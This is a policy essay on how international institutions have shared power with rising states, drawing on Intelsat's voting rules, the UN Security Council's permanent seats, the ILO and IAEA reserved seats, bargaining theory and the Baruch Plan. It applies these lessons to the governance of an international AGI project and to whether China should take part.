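Washington was in a hurry, partly because it was losing the space race and wanted a quick success. The telephone company AT&T was also planning its own network of medium-altitude satellites, which would move across the sky. That network would have needed many satellites and expensive ground stations, and would probably have served only rich countries. American officials preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler stations. They also wanted the system in place before new Atlantic cables, planned for 1966, could take its traffic.

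The Americans left the United Nations and the developing countries out of the first negotiations to save time. They expected both to want one vote per country, and they feared that the Soviet Union would use the UN to cause delay. The Americans insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to Europe.

Europe's main strength was its unity. *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* describes a standoff in March 1964, when the Europeans refused to let COMSAT deal with governments one at a time. A British official had told the Americans that the political stake was "enormous", because Britain and France agreed on every point and were leading the rest of Europe together. Within days the State Department had promised to send a delegation.

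All sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans wanted a second negotiation when they would be stronger. The American negotiators expected to make promises about the next agreement in exchange for control of the first, and they tried to make the first one last as long as possible.

### The voting arithmetic of 1964

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) lists a quota for each founding member, which determined its votes and its share of the costs. The founders budgeted $200 million, so the American quota of 61 percent came to $122 million. When new members joined, every existing quota shrank in proportion, but the newcomers' original quotas could total no more than 17 percent.

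| Member | Opening quota | Quota if newcomers took the full 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% | 50.6% |
| United Kingdom | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| France | 6.1% | 5.1% |
| West Germany | 6.1% | 5.1% |
| Other European founders | 9.9% | 8.2% |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| New members | None | 17.0% |

The limit on newcomers guaranteed the United States a majority, because its opening share of 61 percent could fall only to 83 percent of that, or 50.6 percent. Forethought gives the opening share as 60.1 percent, but that figure conflicts with the treaty's annex and would not have guaranteed a majority, since 83 percent of 60.1 is 49.9.

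Ordinary questions needed only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could decide them alone. Fourteen kinds of major decision, including the type of satellite, budgets, charges and large contracts, needed the votes of the largest member plus at least 12.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so the Americans needed at least four more from Europe. Any one of Britain, France or West Germany could supply them. If all the European members voted together, they could block a major decision.

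However, a united Europe could delay the main programme for only two months. If the committee that governed Intelsat had not chosen the satellites for global coverage within 60 days, the extra votes needed fell from 12.5 points to 8.5, exactly what Canada, Australia and Japan together held. The same rule applied to the budgets, contracts and launches needed for the first phases of the system.

As new members joined, Europe's position weakened further, because existing members' quotas shrank while the voting thresholds stayed the same. Once newcomers from outside Europe held about 4.4 percent of the votes, they could join Canada, Australia and Japan in supplying the full 12.5 points the Americans needed, and the Americans would not need any European votes. The rules allowed this, but in practice the committee made most of its decisions unanimously.

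The quotas looked formula-based but behaved more like fixed shares, because nobody recalculated them as real traffic developed. *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*, a collection of American negotiating papers, explains that they rested mainly on forecasts of long-distance telephone traffic in 1968. Forethought adds that the count included domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American figure because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The forecasts left out most television and data traffic, as well as countries that would get modern communications for the first time. By October 1967 the Americans expected a "substantial imbalance" between quotas and use.

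### A conference with a date and a host

The interim agreement specified how its replacement would be negotiated in more detail than what the replacement would contain. The governing committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, in a report that represented "all shades of opinion". The American government then had to convene a conference within three months. The parties were to try to bring the new agreement into force by 1 January 1970.

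Any permanent agreement had to preserve the aims of the first treaty, including a single global system, and remain open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, the body that coordinates telecommunications between countries. It also had to protect the members' investments and give every party a chance to help determine general policy. But nothing required a smaller American vote, and the committee had to consider whether to make the interim arrangements permanent.

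The American proposals of 1967 to 1969 tied votes to actual use and capped each member's share at 50 percent. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States would need about 17 percentage points of support from other members instead of 12.5. But it could still block any decision alone, and COMSAT would remain manager "for the foreseeable future".

Naming COMSAT as manager was the weakest part of the American case. The committee's report had graded each idea by its support, in six levels from "unanimous" down to "proposal". The Americans' notes on their own draft show that this idea had reached only the bottom two.

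The conference opened in Washington on 24 February 1969. By then Intelsat had grown from 11 members to 65, and its members accounted for 95 percent of international communications, according to *Intelsat Conference Public Relations, 1969* (1969). The first American chairman expected to need only one meeting, but the talks took 27 months. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise in 1970, a working group turned it into a draft, and the conference agreed on the text in May 1971. Two-thirds of the members had signed by December 1972, and the new agreement took effect in February 1973.

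| | Interim terms, 1964 | American proposals, 1967–1969 | Definitive terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American vote | 61% at first, never less than 50.6% | Share of use, up to 50% | Share of use, up to 40% |
| Major decisions | American votes plus 12.5 points, or 8.5 for some after 60 days | Two-thirds of votes | Two-thirds of votes, or nearly all the governors |
| Manager | COMSAT | COMSAT for the foreseeable future | COMSAT until 1979, then Intelsat's own staff |
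| Assembly of all members | None | A majority of members holding two-thirds of investment | One vote per country |
| Separate international systems | Not allowed | Not allowed for public services | Possible after review by the Assembly |

A member with 40 percent of the vote could still prevent a two-thirds majority. The new agreement therefore also let Intelsat's board decide by the votes of all but three of its governors, regardless of those three governors' shares, so the United States could no longer block a decision by itself.

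The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) replaced the forecasts with shares that matched each member's portion of total use, subject to a small minimum. A member that used the satellites more would gain votes without a new negotiation, but would also pay more of the capital costs.

The Americans did better on the Assembly. In 1968 a White House office had warned that the Assembly might become too powerful, and had said its role should be like that of a shareholders' meeting (Office of Telecommunications Management's *Memorandum for Mr. Leonard Marks* (1968)). Every country got an equal vote in the Assembly, which decided on amendments but otherwise mostly gave views and recommendations. Daily control went to the board, where votes were weighted by use of the system.

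### Why did the Americans keep the promise?

The legal duty to negotiate explains why the conference met. This treaty named the government that had to act and gave it a deadline, whereas the UN Charter guaranteed only a vote on whether to hold a conference. The committee reported in December 1968, and the United States opened the conference within three months. Officials also took later obligations to Intelsat seriously. In March 1971 Bertram Rein of the State Department objected to a draft of Rogers's *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon*. He thought Rogers should ask Nixon directly how far he would let launch guarantees for Europe conflict with those obligations.

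But the duty cannot explain what the conference agreed. The Americans could have kept to their opening terms, which would have left the interim agreement in force. They did benefit from the three-year delay in the new terms, after which COMSAT's six-year contract kept it in charge of the satellites until 1979.

The United States could make concessions more easily once the network was running, because a majority vote then mattered less. The Americans had cared most about the early decisions, especially the choice of satellite, and they had won those. Intelsat used geostationary satellites and reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

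Control of Intelsat was still worth a good deal to COMSAT. In *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (Seavey, 1985), Washburn, the diplomat who led the American delegation from the end of 1969, recalled that COMSAT's negotiator fought hard and that its chairman seemed to take the outcome as a personal defeat. The delegates spent weeks on the role of the manager and on regional systems. If lower stakes alone explained the result, the talks would probably have been shorter.

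The need for other countries' ground stations and traffic is a better explanation. A satellite link has two ends, and foreign telephone administrations controlled one of them. Washburn told Seavey that COMSAT accepted change because Intelsat's membership was growing quickly and COMSAT knew the organisation had to evolve. COMSAT also expected American use to grow more slowly than everyone else's combined, so its share would fall anyway under a rule based on use. A 40 percent cap therefore reduced COMSAT's share less in the long run than it appeared to in 1971.

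Washburn had reasons to remember the outcome kindly, since he had negotiated it and was speaking to COMSAT's own history project, but the membership figures support his account. A consortium of 11 countries could accept an American majority more easily than one of 65, most of whose members had not helped write the original terms. Any member could leave on three months' notice and send more of its calls by cable, though it would still owe its share of existing commitments.

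European technical progress had much less influence on the voting terms. In 1971 Europe was three years from its first communications satellite and eight from its first launcher. In 1968 the White House office had concluded that the United States could protect Intelsat only through its control of launches, because nobody in Western Europe could build a regional system without American rockets. It advised refusing to launch any satellite that would undermine the global system.

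The prospect of European progress did affect the dispute over separate systems. France wanted a satellite that could link French-speaking countries, including Quebec and parts of Africa. The White House memorandum described a French vision of three regional networks, with the United States dominant in the Americas, France in Europe and Africa, and the Soviet Union in Asia. An American refusal to launch European satellites might keep France inside Intelsat for a time, but it also gave Europe a reason to build its own rockets.

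In *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, Johnson told COMSAT in January 1971 how Washington hoped to avoid this. The United States would guarantee launches for approved regional satellites if Europe joined the American post-Apollo space programme. Europe might then spend its money on that programme and give up its own launcher. Johnson thought this would also benefit COMSAT and Intelsat.

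Under the draft treaty, the Assembly would judge by a two-thirds vote whether a separate system would cause Intelsat significant economic harm, but the text did not make clear whether the system counted as approved if neither side won two-thirds. Johnson proposed to treat the lack of a favourable vote as a rejection, so the countries that wanted the new system would have to win two-thirds. He saw "only the remotest possibility" of a favourable vote if the United States was opposed. By August he was proposing to guarantee a launch even without such a vote, as long as the United States did not object, according to a NASA memorandum, *Items of Interest* (1971).

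Johnson's confidence suggests that the Americans could accept a smaller vote partly because they expected to keep much of their influence through rockets, money and allies. Intelsat's members usually tried to agree unanimously, so a country with 40 percent of the votes and control of the launches would rarely lose an important argument.

The treaty brought the Americans into negotiations, and their need for a large and willing membership was probably the main reason they made concessions. Because of the early successes and the expected decline in their share of use, they had less to lose by conceding. It is hard to conclude more from one case, because all these pressures pushed in the same direction.

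### An unusually easy promise to keep

Intelsat began as an agreement among allies. The countries that would gain votes were mostly friends of the United States or countries whose friendship it wanted, and a stronger France or Japan did not threaten American survival. The Soviet Union, the rival whose gains Washington feared most, stayed outside, so the Americans did not have to share control with an enemy. The Soviets proposed their own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1968. Its founding agreement appealed to the sovereignty, independence and equality of states, an attractive contrast with Intelsat's weighted votes. Intersputnik remained small, but competition with it gave the Americans another reason to keep Intelsat's members happy.

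The technology was also mainly commercial. The American armed forces set up separate satellite systems for secret communications, so the United States could be outvoted in Intelsat and still control those systems. Sweden and Austria had said in 1964 that they could not join a system if half of it was reserved for the American military. The United States would also have found such a shared system much harder to hand over.

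All sides also expected the American lead to shrink. If it had been compounding, Washington would have had less reason to offer the bargain, and the Europeans would have been in a weaker position when they returned to renegotiate.

The United States also remained free to support satellite systems outside Intelsat. Europe had wanted regional systems and the Americans had resisted them, but the final treaty made the Assembly's findings on separate systems advisory and set no penalties for ignoring them. In 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat. Washburn pointed out the following year that even if the Assembly found that their satellites would cause significant harm, the United States could proceed with them and remain a member.

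## Can the founders identify and admit the powers that will rise?

Under Intelsat's final rules, a country gained votes as it used the satellites more, so nobody had to predict in 1971 which countries would use them most. The founders of the Security Council had to name its permanent members, so they were betting on which countries would still matter decades later, and their largest bet was on China.

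### Roosevelt's bet on China

In 1943 China was fighting for survival against Japan, and its government controlled only part of the country. President Roosevelt nevertheless told Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, that China should be one of the four powers policing the postwar world. Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins, whose memorandum of the meeting appears in the Jewish Virtual Library's *U.S. Policy During WWII*, thought Eden remained unconvinced. Hopkins also noted that Roosevelt expected China to side with the United States in any serious conflict with Russia. Churchill feared China would also side with the Americans against the British Empire.

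Stalin also had doubts. At Tehran that November, he told Roosevelt that China would not be very powerful at the end of the war and that European states would resent its authority over them. According to the American minutes in the Office of the Historian's *Bohlen Collection*, Roosevelt replied that he knew China was weak but was "thinking farther into the future". He said China had 400 million people, and he would rather have them as friends than as a source of trouble.

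Roosevelt was right that China would become powerful, though most of its economic rise came more than half a century later. He also expected it to side with the United States, but the Communists won the civil war in 1949, allied with the Soviet Union in February 1950 and were fighting American troops in Korea by the end of that year. In the 1970s China and the United States drew together against the Soviet Union, much as Roosevelt had expected.

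The founders also foresaw a rise they did not intend to accommodate. At Tehran, Stalin predicted that Germany would recover completely within 15 to 20 years unless the Allies prevented it. He wanted them to control strong points around Germany and Japan, and Roosevelt agreed. By the mid-1960s, West Germany and Japan were among the world's largest economies, but neither had a permanent seat.

### The importance of a sponsor

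The French seat had less to do with the future. Stalin says in other minutes from Tehran, in the Office of the Historian's *Bohlen Collection*, that the "real physical France" was helping Germany under Marshal Pétain. Churchill was the one who pressed for France. Van der Merwe and Hadshar report that he wanted another European power to balance American influence in the West, and that the French had to be persuaded to accept the seat. Britain also needed help with the costs of policing Europe and the colonial world.

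Brazil came closest to getting a sixth seat. It had given the Allies air bases and troops, and Roosevelt wanted a dependable Latin American partner on the Council. Garcia (2011), in *De como o Brasil quase se tornou membro permanente*, describes how the American delegation raised the idea at Dumbarton Oaks on 28 August 1944 without having consulted Brazil. The British and Soviet delegates wanted to stop at five. Three days later the American delegation unanimously advised Roosevelt to drop the idea, arguing that Brazil was not a great power, that its political and economic future was uncertain, and that its military capacity was doubtful.

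As Garcia points out, most of these objections applied equally to China and France in 1944, but Brazil lacked the support those two had among the other great powers. Brazil had no diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union, which expected it to vote with the Americans. Britain could hardly support Brazil while leaving out Canada and Australia. Roosevelt called Brazil a card up his sleeve, but he died before the San Francisco conference, and Brazil settled for American help in winning an elected seat.

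Edward Stettinius, who led the American delegation, did propose a way to correct the list later, through a general provision authorising more permanent seats. According to Stettinius's *Progress Report on Dumbarton Oaks Conversations*, the British delegate hoped that no such provision would be necessary and the Soviet delegate thought it unsuitable at that stage. The British delegate added that members could always amend the Charter. But any permanent member can block an amendment, and nobody has added a permanent seat since.

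India did not get even that far. The Human Security Centre attributes this to India's "anomalous status" as a founding member of the UN that did not yet govern itself, and to its lack of a zealous sponsor. Yet Roosevelt's main argument for China applied almost as well to India, where the 1941 census counted 389 million people.

### Who was China?

The UN Charter still names "the Republic of China" as a permanent member of the Security Council, but it has no rule for choosing between rival governments. After losing the mainland in 1949, the Republic's government moved to Taiwan and kept the seat for 22 years. In 1955 it vetoed Mongolia's admission to the UN. The People's Republic in Beijing, which governed more than half a billion people, had no vote.

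The Soviet Union began boycotting the Council over China's seat in January 1950, so it was absent that June and could not veto the American-sponsored resolutions against North Korea's invasion of the South.

In August, State Department officials suggested to Vijaya Lakshmi Pandit, India's ambassador in Washington, that India might take China's place. She reported this to her brother, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru, who replied that India was entitled to a seat but that "we are not going in at the cost of China" (Harder 2015, *Not at the Cost of China*). Harder considers the approach informal but sincere, while The Hindu calls it a vague feeler meant to draw India into an alliance with the West. When the Soviet premier sounded Nehru out about a sixth seat in 1955, Nehru again said that China's admission should come first.

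Nehru thought that great powers had to be accommodated because treating them as outcasts could make them dangerous. The Diplomat's *Why Did Nehru Want the People's Republic of China in the United Nations* (2018) recounts him telling India's parliament in 1950 that China was a great power "regardless of whether you like or dislike it". Harder notes that in September 1950, however, American officials wanted to keep the government on Taiwan in the Council because they considered its voting support indispensable.

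The General Assembly finally recognised Beijing's representatives on 25 October 1971, by 76 votes to 35. The decision changed who spoke for China without amending the Charter, so no permanent member could veto it. A settlement that names its members therefore needs a rule for deciding who represents them. If it named AI companies, it would also have to cover mergers, breakups and nationalisation.

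### Seats for whoever qualifies

The founders can set criteria for seats instead of naming the members who will hold them. The International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets labour standards, has done this since 1919. The original treaty text, in the Office of the Historian's *Chapter I.—Organisation (Art. 387 to 399)*, reserves eight of the twelve government seats on the ILO's Governing Body for members "of the chief industrial importance". The Council of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, was to settle any question about which members qualified.

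Statisticians had to decide what to count. *The development dichotomy* (Gidney, 2023) explains that the ILO relied on relative economic indicators, which produced a heavily European Governing Body. India, then a British colony whose economy was large in total but less developed relative to its size, challenged the choice of measure.

India won its seat in 1922, displacing Switzerland and beating Poland, which had French support. The New Zealand Herald's *The League of Nations* (1922) observed that the British Empire now had three seats out of eight. Britain still controlled India's delegation, so it had its own reasons to welcome the result. But the treaty also let India claim a seat and required a body to rule on that claim. India had no such right in 1945, when the great powers chose the permanent members.

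According to India's Ministry of Labour and Employment, India has held its reserved seat at the ILO ever since and is now one of ten countries that have one. The other nine include Brazil, Germany and Japan, so all four countries campaigning together for permanent Security Council seats already have reserved seats at the ILO.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, uses a similar criterion. Its statute reserves places on the Board of Governors for the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", and for the most advanced member in any region that has none of the ten. The outgoing Board decides which countries qualify.

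In 1977 the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency replaced South Africa with Egypt as the African member, although South Africa had a much larger nuclear industry and was secretly developing nuclear weapons. Governments had good reasons to exclude the apartheid regime, but those reasons were unrelated to its technology. After China joined the agency in 1984, the members raised the number of reserved places on the Board from nine to ten so that China could have one without displacing another country. The US House of Representatives long added seats in the same way to keep states from losing any.

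| Body | Who has a reserved seat | Who decides | How a rising country got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Five named countries | All members by amendment, which any of the five can block | No new permanent seat since 1945, but Beijing took over China's in 1971 |
| ILO | Ten members of chief industrial importance, originally eight | The League Council at first, now the Governing Body, with an appeal to all members | India displaced Switzerland in 1922 |
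| IAEA | Ten members most advanced in atomic technology, plus regional members | The outgoing Board | The members added a tenth place after China joined |

A criterion gives a rising country a better chance than a list of names does, but it works less well when the members who hold the seats also judge who qualifies. The International Labour Organization's rules require an impartial committee to examine which countries qualify for reserved seats before the Governing Body decides. Reopening the list is still delicate. The Permanent Mission of India in Geneva has questioned the mandate for a proposed review of which members qualify, and would rather see progress on a 1986 amendment that would abolish the reserved seats. India has ratified the amendment, but it cannot take effect unless at least four of the other nine countries with reserved seats ratify it too.

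### Why members turn away useful newcomers

Existing members may keep a newcomer out even when everyone can see that it would be useful. In *Dynamic Voting in Clubs*, first circulated in 1999, the economist Kevin Roberts studies a club whose current members vote on how large it should be. Each newcomer also gets a vote, so a majority may reject a newcomer it would otherwise want because it fears what the larger club would vote for next.

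Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2012) extend this reasoning to political systems in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*. They show that people who care enough about the future may keep an arrangement they dislike because the one they prefer would soon give way to something worse.

Suppose A leads a project with 60 percent of the votes and B has the other 40. A rising actor, C, offers to contribute its computing power in return for 25 percent of the votes, which would leave A with 45 and B with 30. The table gives each actor's yearly benefit.

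| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C stays out | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| C joins on the agreed terms | 60 | 35 | 25 |
| B and C later vote for equal benefits | 40 | 40 | 40 |

All three do better at first if C joins. But if a simple majority can change the terms, B and C can then use their combined 55 percent of the votes to divide the benefits equally. A would get 500 units over ten years if C stayed out, but only 420 if C joined and the terms changed after one year, so A uses its current 60 percent of the votes to reject C. This leaves B and C worse off as well, and they cannot solve the problem just by promising not to vote together.

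A would accept C if the original terms were guaranteed for more than five of the ten years. It would also accept C if changing the terms required two-thirds of the votes, since B and C together would fall short. But under that voting rule, C could not raise its share without A's consent, however powerful it became. The rule that makes A willing to admit C would therefore also stop the settlement from adjusting to C's rise. Intelsat's limit on newcomers' quotas gave the Americans similar protection in 1964.

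The great powers made this kind of calculation in 1944, when Churchill and Stalin both worried about how the newcomers would vote. But the model fits the Security Council only loosely, because the veto already protected permanent members from being outvoted on anything important. Adding a sixth permanent member would have given another country the power to block the rest.

### Who might rise in AI?

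Companies are the hardest to predict. In early 2023, anyone reserving a seat for the leading developer of open-weight models would probably have chosen Meta. Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model in late 2026, was not founded until March 2023. Giving such a developer a seat would also give the other members limited influence over how its models are used, because people who had already downloaded them could keep using them whatever the developer agreed to.

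Countries rise and fall more slowly, but forecasters have been badly wrong about them too. In the 1961 edition of his economics textbook, a standard work in American universities, Paul Samuelson suggested that the Soviet economy might overtake the American one as early as 1984. Around 1990 many people expected Japan's economy to overtake America's, but Japan now produces 3.3 percent of world output.

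The countries that supply advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, such as Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, are already powerful. They may become less so if other countries learn to make what they sell, so their importance today doesn't predict their importance later. They have a strong claim to an early seat because at least one founder needs them now, and France got a seat in 1945 for the same reason.

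Other middle powers have money, energy or large markets but are far from building a leading model alone. Their prospects depend heavily on whether they work together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) suggests that democracies outside the United States form a coalition before they negotiate with Washington, as the Europeans did over Intelsat. If AGI were still some way off, they could also threaten to build it themselves through an "Airbus for AGI".

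China is the easiest rising power to identify. It already has one of the world's two largest economies and is months behind the American leaders in AI, so including it now would take much less foresight than it did in 1943. But Roosevelt could present China as a wartime ally, while American officials now see it as their main rival.

### Should a settlement include China?

Forethought proposes that the United States develop AGI with eight other democracies, chosen because they already share intelligence or are essential to the chip supply chain. China would be encouraged to join later, because Forethought presumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder. Taiwan would be one of the most useful founders, since it makes most of the world's most advanced chips. The proposal leaves it out because the old dispute over who represents China would make Chinese participation less likely.

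There are good reasons to start with a small group. It can agree faster, as Intelsat's founders did, and each additional member makes the model harder to protect from theft. Forethought also argues that a coalition of democracies is unlikely to become a dictatorship, because its members would demand checks on one another for fear of losing power, and few democratic leaders want to be dictators. A UN-led project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but it would require more concessions to authoritarian governments and could become deadlocked in the Security Council.

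Leaving China out could lead to a race or a conflict. This is Nehru's argument again, and it is stronger for AI than it was for the UN because an excluded country only months behind could still hope to catch up. Forethought proposes offering outside countries that stop training the most advanced models cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, a share of the equity, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

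This probably wouldn't satisfy China. Later members could buy up to 23 percent of the equity, which gives countries votes. But the founders would keep 67 percent, just over the two-thirds of votes needed for major decisions. Even if China bought all 23 percent, the founders could outvote it on what the AGI should do and whom it should serve. As in the three-member example, the founders could safely admit a rising actor because it would have so little power.

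Whether China has to be included depends on what the settlement is for. Intelsat succeeded without the Soviet Union because running a telephone network does not require rivals to hold back. But an agreement to slow AI development would achieve little if the country in second place did not slow down too.

The case for a small group is also weaker for such an agreement than for a joint project. China could help decide when everyone may resume training without seeing anyone's model, and a vote on the pace of development is less dangerous than a vote on what an AGI should do. The main risk is deadlock, since a Chinese veto could hold up decisions as the Soviet one did at the UN. But a founding group that builds AGI without China would probably need China to agree to wait in the meantime.

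## Is an early promise to share power credible?

China would agree to wait only if it expected something in return, and would have to judge whether the leader would still keep its promise after building AGI. The leader would have a similar worry about any rising actor, since a country that accepts modest terms while it is weak may demand better ones later. Ikenberry thinks institutions can bind leaders to such promises. Research on the causes of war explains why the promises can fail even when both sides make them sincerely.

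War is costly, so two governments that agree on who would probably win can usually find a division that leaves both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why they sometimes fight anyway. Part of the answer is the commitment problem, which arises because no authority above states can enforce their agreements.

### Two years, 100 units a year

In an invented example, a leading state and a rising actor have 100 units to divide this year and another 100 next year. If the leader fights now, it has a 0.7 chance of winning, and the winner takes both years' units. The leader would lose 15 units by fighting, whether or not it won, so its expected gain from fighting is 125 units (0.7 × 200 − 15).

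If the leader waits until next year, its chance of winning a fight falls to 0.3. Fighting then would cost it 10 units, so its expected payoff would be 20 (0.3 × 100 − 10). The rising actor can therefore offer it 20 next year, and the leader would do no better by refusing. Even if the rising actor gives it all 100 units this year, the leader ends up with 120 in total, which is less than it expects from attacking now, so it attacks.

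If the rising actor could bind itself to leave the leader 30 units next year, waiting could be worth up to 130 to the leader, which makes peace possible. Getting 95 units this year and 30 next year would match the 125 the leader expects from war. The rising actor would get the remaining 75, compared with at most 60 from war, before subtracting its own costs. It would gain by binding itself, but when next year came, it would want to leave the leader only 20.

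Like the declining state Fearon describes, the leader in this example "fears the peace it will have to accept" later. It does not expect an attack, and neither side misunderstands the other or wants war for its own sake.

The example assumes, as Fearon does, that the rising actor makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand next year. If the rising actor would also lose 10 units in a later fight, and the two sides split equally what they gained by avoiding it, the leader would get 30 without any guarantee, and war would be unnecessary.

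*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a stricter condition that holds whoever makes the offers. Bargaining breaks down if power shifts between rounds by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the total to be divided minus what the two sides could secure by fighting. Suppose the leader's chance of winning fell to 0.1 instead of 0.3. The rising actor could get 80 next year by fighting, so it would concede at most 20, and the leader would attack now even if it could set next year's terms.

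The speed of the shift therefore matters a great deal. Suppose, in Powell's version, that war would destroy a fifth of everything at stake and both sides care almost as much about the future as the present. War is then certain only if the chance of winning moves by more than 25 percentage points in one step. The same total shift, spread over several rounds, need not cause a war. This is another argument for limiting how fast votes can move in a settlement.

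The example also shows why letting votes follow power may not be enough. That would satisfy the rising actor, but it could give the declining one a reason to fight while it still can. The settlement needs to guarantee the declining actor a minimum share while letting the rising actor's share grow.

The floor does not have to preserve the old balance. In the example, any guarantee of at least 25 units would be enough. A guarantee of 30 would still let the leader's share fall a long way, to match its chance of winning. The rising actor would give up only the 10 units it could otherwise extract because the leader wants to avoid a fight.

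### When the leader makes the promise

A leader in AI might ask a rival to stop training its most advanced models for a year and promise it half the benefits afterwards. Suppose the benefits total 100 units, and competing for them later would use up 10 units of the rival's own resources. If the rival keeps training, it has an even chance of winning that contest, so it can expect 40 units on average. If it stops, its chance falls to 0.1 and it can expect nothing, so the leader could keep everything despite its promise. A rival that foresees this will refuse unless it gets at least 40 units in advance, in a form the leader cannot take back.

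Fearon describes the same problem with strategic territory. In 1939 Stalin wanted some small Finnish islands, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected the Soviet Union to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

Dividing a concession into small pieces can help keep the peace, but it does less to protect the side making the concessions. Powell describes a later result of Fearon's in which two states never fight as long as each concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. They may fight if one concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds abruptly. In Fearon's result, the stronger state keeps asking for a little more, and the other keeps agreeing because each demand is just worth accepting.

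*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops it. The historical evidence is a reason for some caution about this finding. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, and Russia could not credibly promise that it would restrain itself in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon concludes only that this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

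### Who goes first?

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945–1949 is a closer parallel to a temporary lead in AI. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science officials, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how the United States came to offer to give up its monopoly if no other country built the bomb.

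A committee led by David Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, a State Department official, completed the first detailed plan for international control of atomic energy in March 1946, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer among its advisers. The committee thought inspection alone would not be enough, so it proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. The authority would spread those plants among several countries, so that no country would have a decisive advantage if the agreement collapsed. The plants' locations, rather than voting rights, would give each country some minimum protection.

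President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the international authority but left more of the industry in private hands and added "swift, and sure punishment" for violators. In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said that a country needs "more than words to reassure it" before it gives up a winning weapon. The United States would therefore stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only after an adequate system of control was working.

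The Soviet Union also needed more than a promise. The plan called for an early survey of its uranium and other resources, while the United States would still be making bombs. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviets had only two bargaining assets, their scientific progress and their raw materials, and that the Americans knew neither. The plan required the Soviets to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a hidden American veto.

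Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a proposal that reversed the order.

| | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Create an international authority and survey raw materials | Ban atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up once controls work | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
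| Dangerous plants | The authority owns or manages them | National governments keep them |
| Punishment | No country can veto it | National laws apply, and the Security Council veto remains |
| Who takes the larger early risk | The Soviet Union | The United States |

In *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946), a cable sent that evening, Australian diplomats reported that the Soviets wanted a committee to study policing and sanctions. So the Americans would have had to agree to disarm before anyone had settled how to detect a secret Soviet programme. Gromyko later said that the Security Council could impose sanctions, but he thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection. According to *Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report on Papers Past, he argued that no inspection could guarantee peace and that control depended on cooperation among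 nations.

Because of the commitment problem, whichever side acted first would be taking a risk, and each side was asking the other to take it. If the Soviets disclosed their sites first, the Americans could keep their bombs and use the information to choose targets. If the Americans disarmed first, the Soviets could finish a bomb in secret.

Smaller, alternating steps might have reduced the risk. An earlier State Department plan, which the Soviets saw in December 1945, would have allowed work on one stage to begin before the previous stage was complete. But some steps are hard to divide or reverse. For example, a list of Soviet nuclear sites would still be useful to American bombers if the agreement broke down.

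### The dispute over the veto

Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto its own punishment. The UN Charter let the Soviet Union block Security Council action against itself, so on paper his demand closed an obvious gap.

Several prominent Americans, including Acheson, Wallace and the commentator Walter Lippmann, thought removing the veto was pointless. If a great power built bombs in violation of the treaty, the others would be free to respond, by war if necessary, whatever happened in the Security Council. Removing the veto would not make that war any less destructive. Zaidi and Dafoe agree with the critics and suggest that Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he had little room to compromise.

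The Soviets cared about the veto because the United States and its friends had most of the votes at the UN. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, predicted that an international control body would probably be American in practice. Dropping the veto thus offered the United States little extra safety and made the plan look more threatening to Moscow.

The gap between the American and Soviet positions on inspection did narrow. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses Stalin's papers to show that in November he approved a proposal for permanent international control, with special inspection bodies. By the end of the year, Gromyko accepted that inspectors could decide by majority vote in appropriate cases, though he still wanted a veto over sanctions.

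On 30 December the commission adopted a report that included Baruch's ban on the veto. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Kihss 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. The talks were suspended in November 1949 (Wu 1972, *The Baruch Plan*). By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

### Could any version have succeeded?

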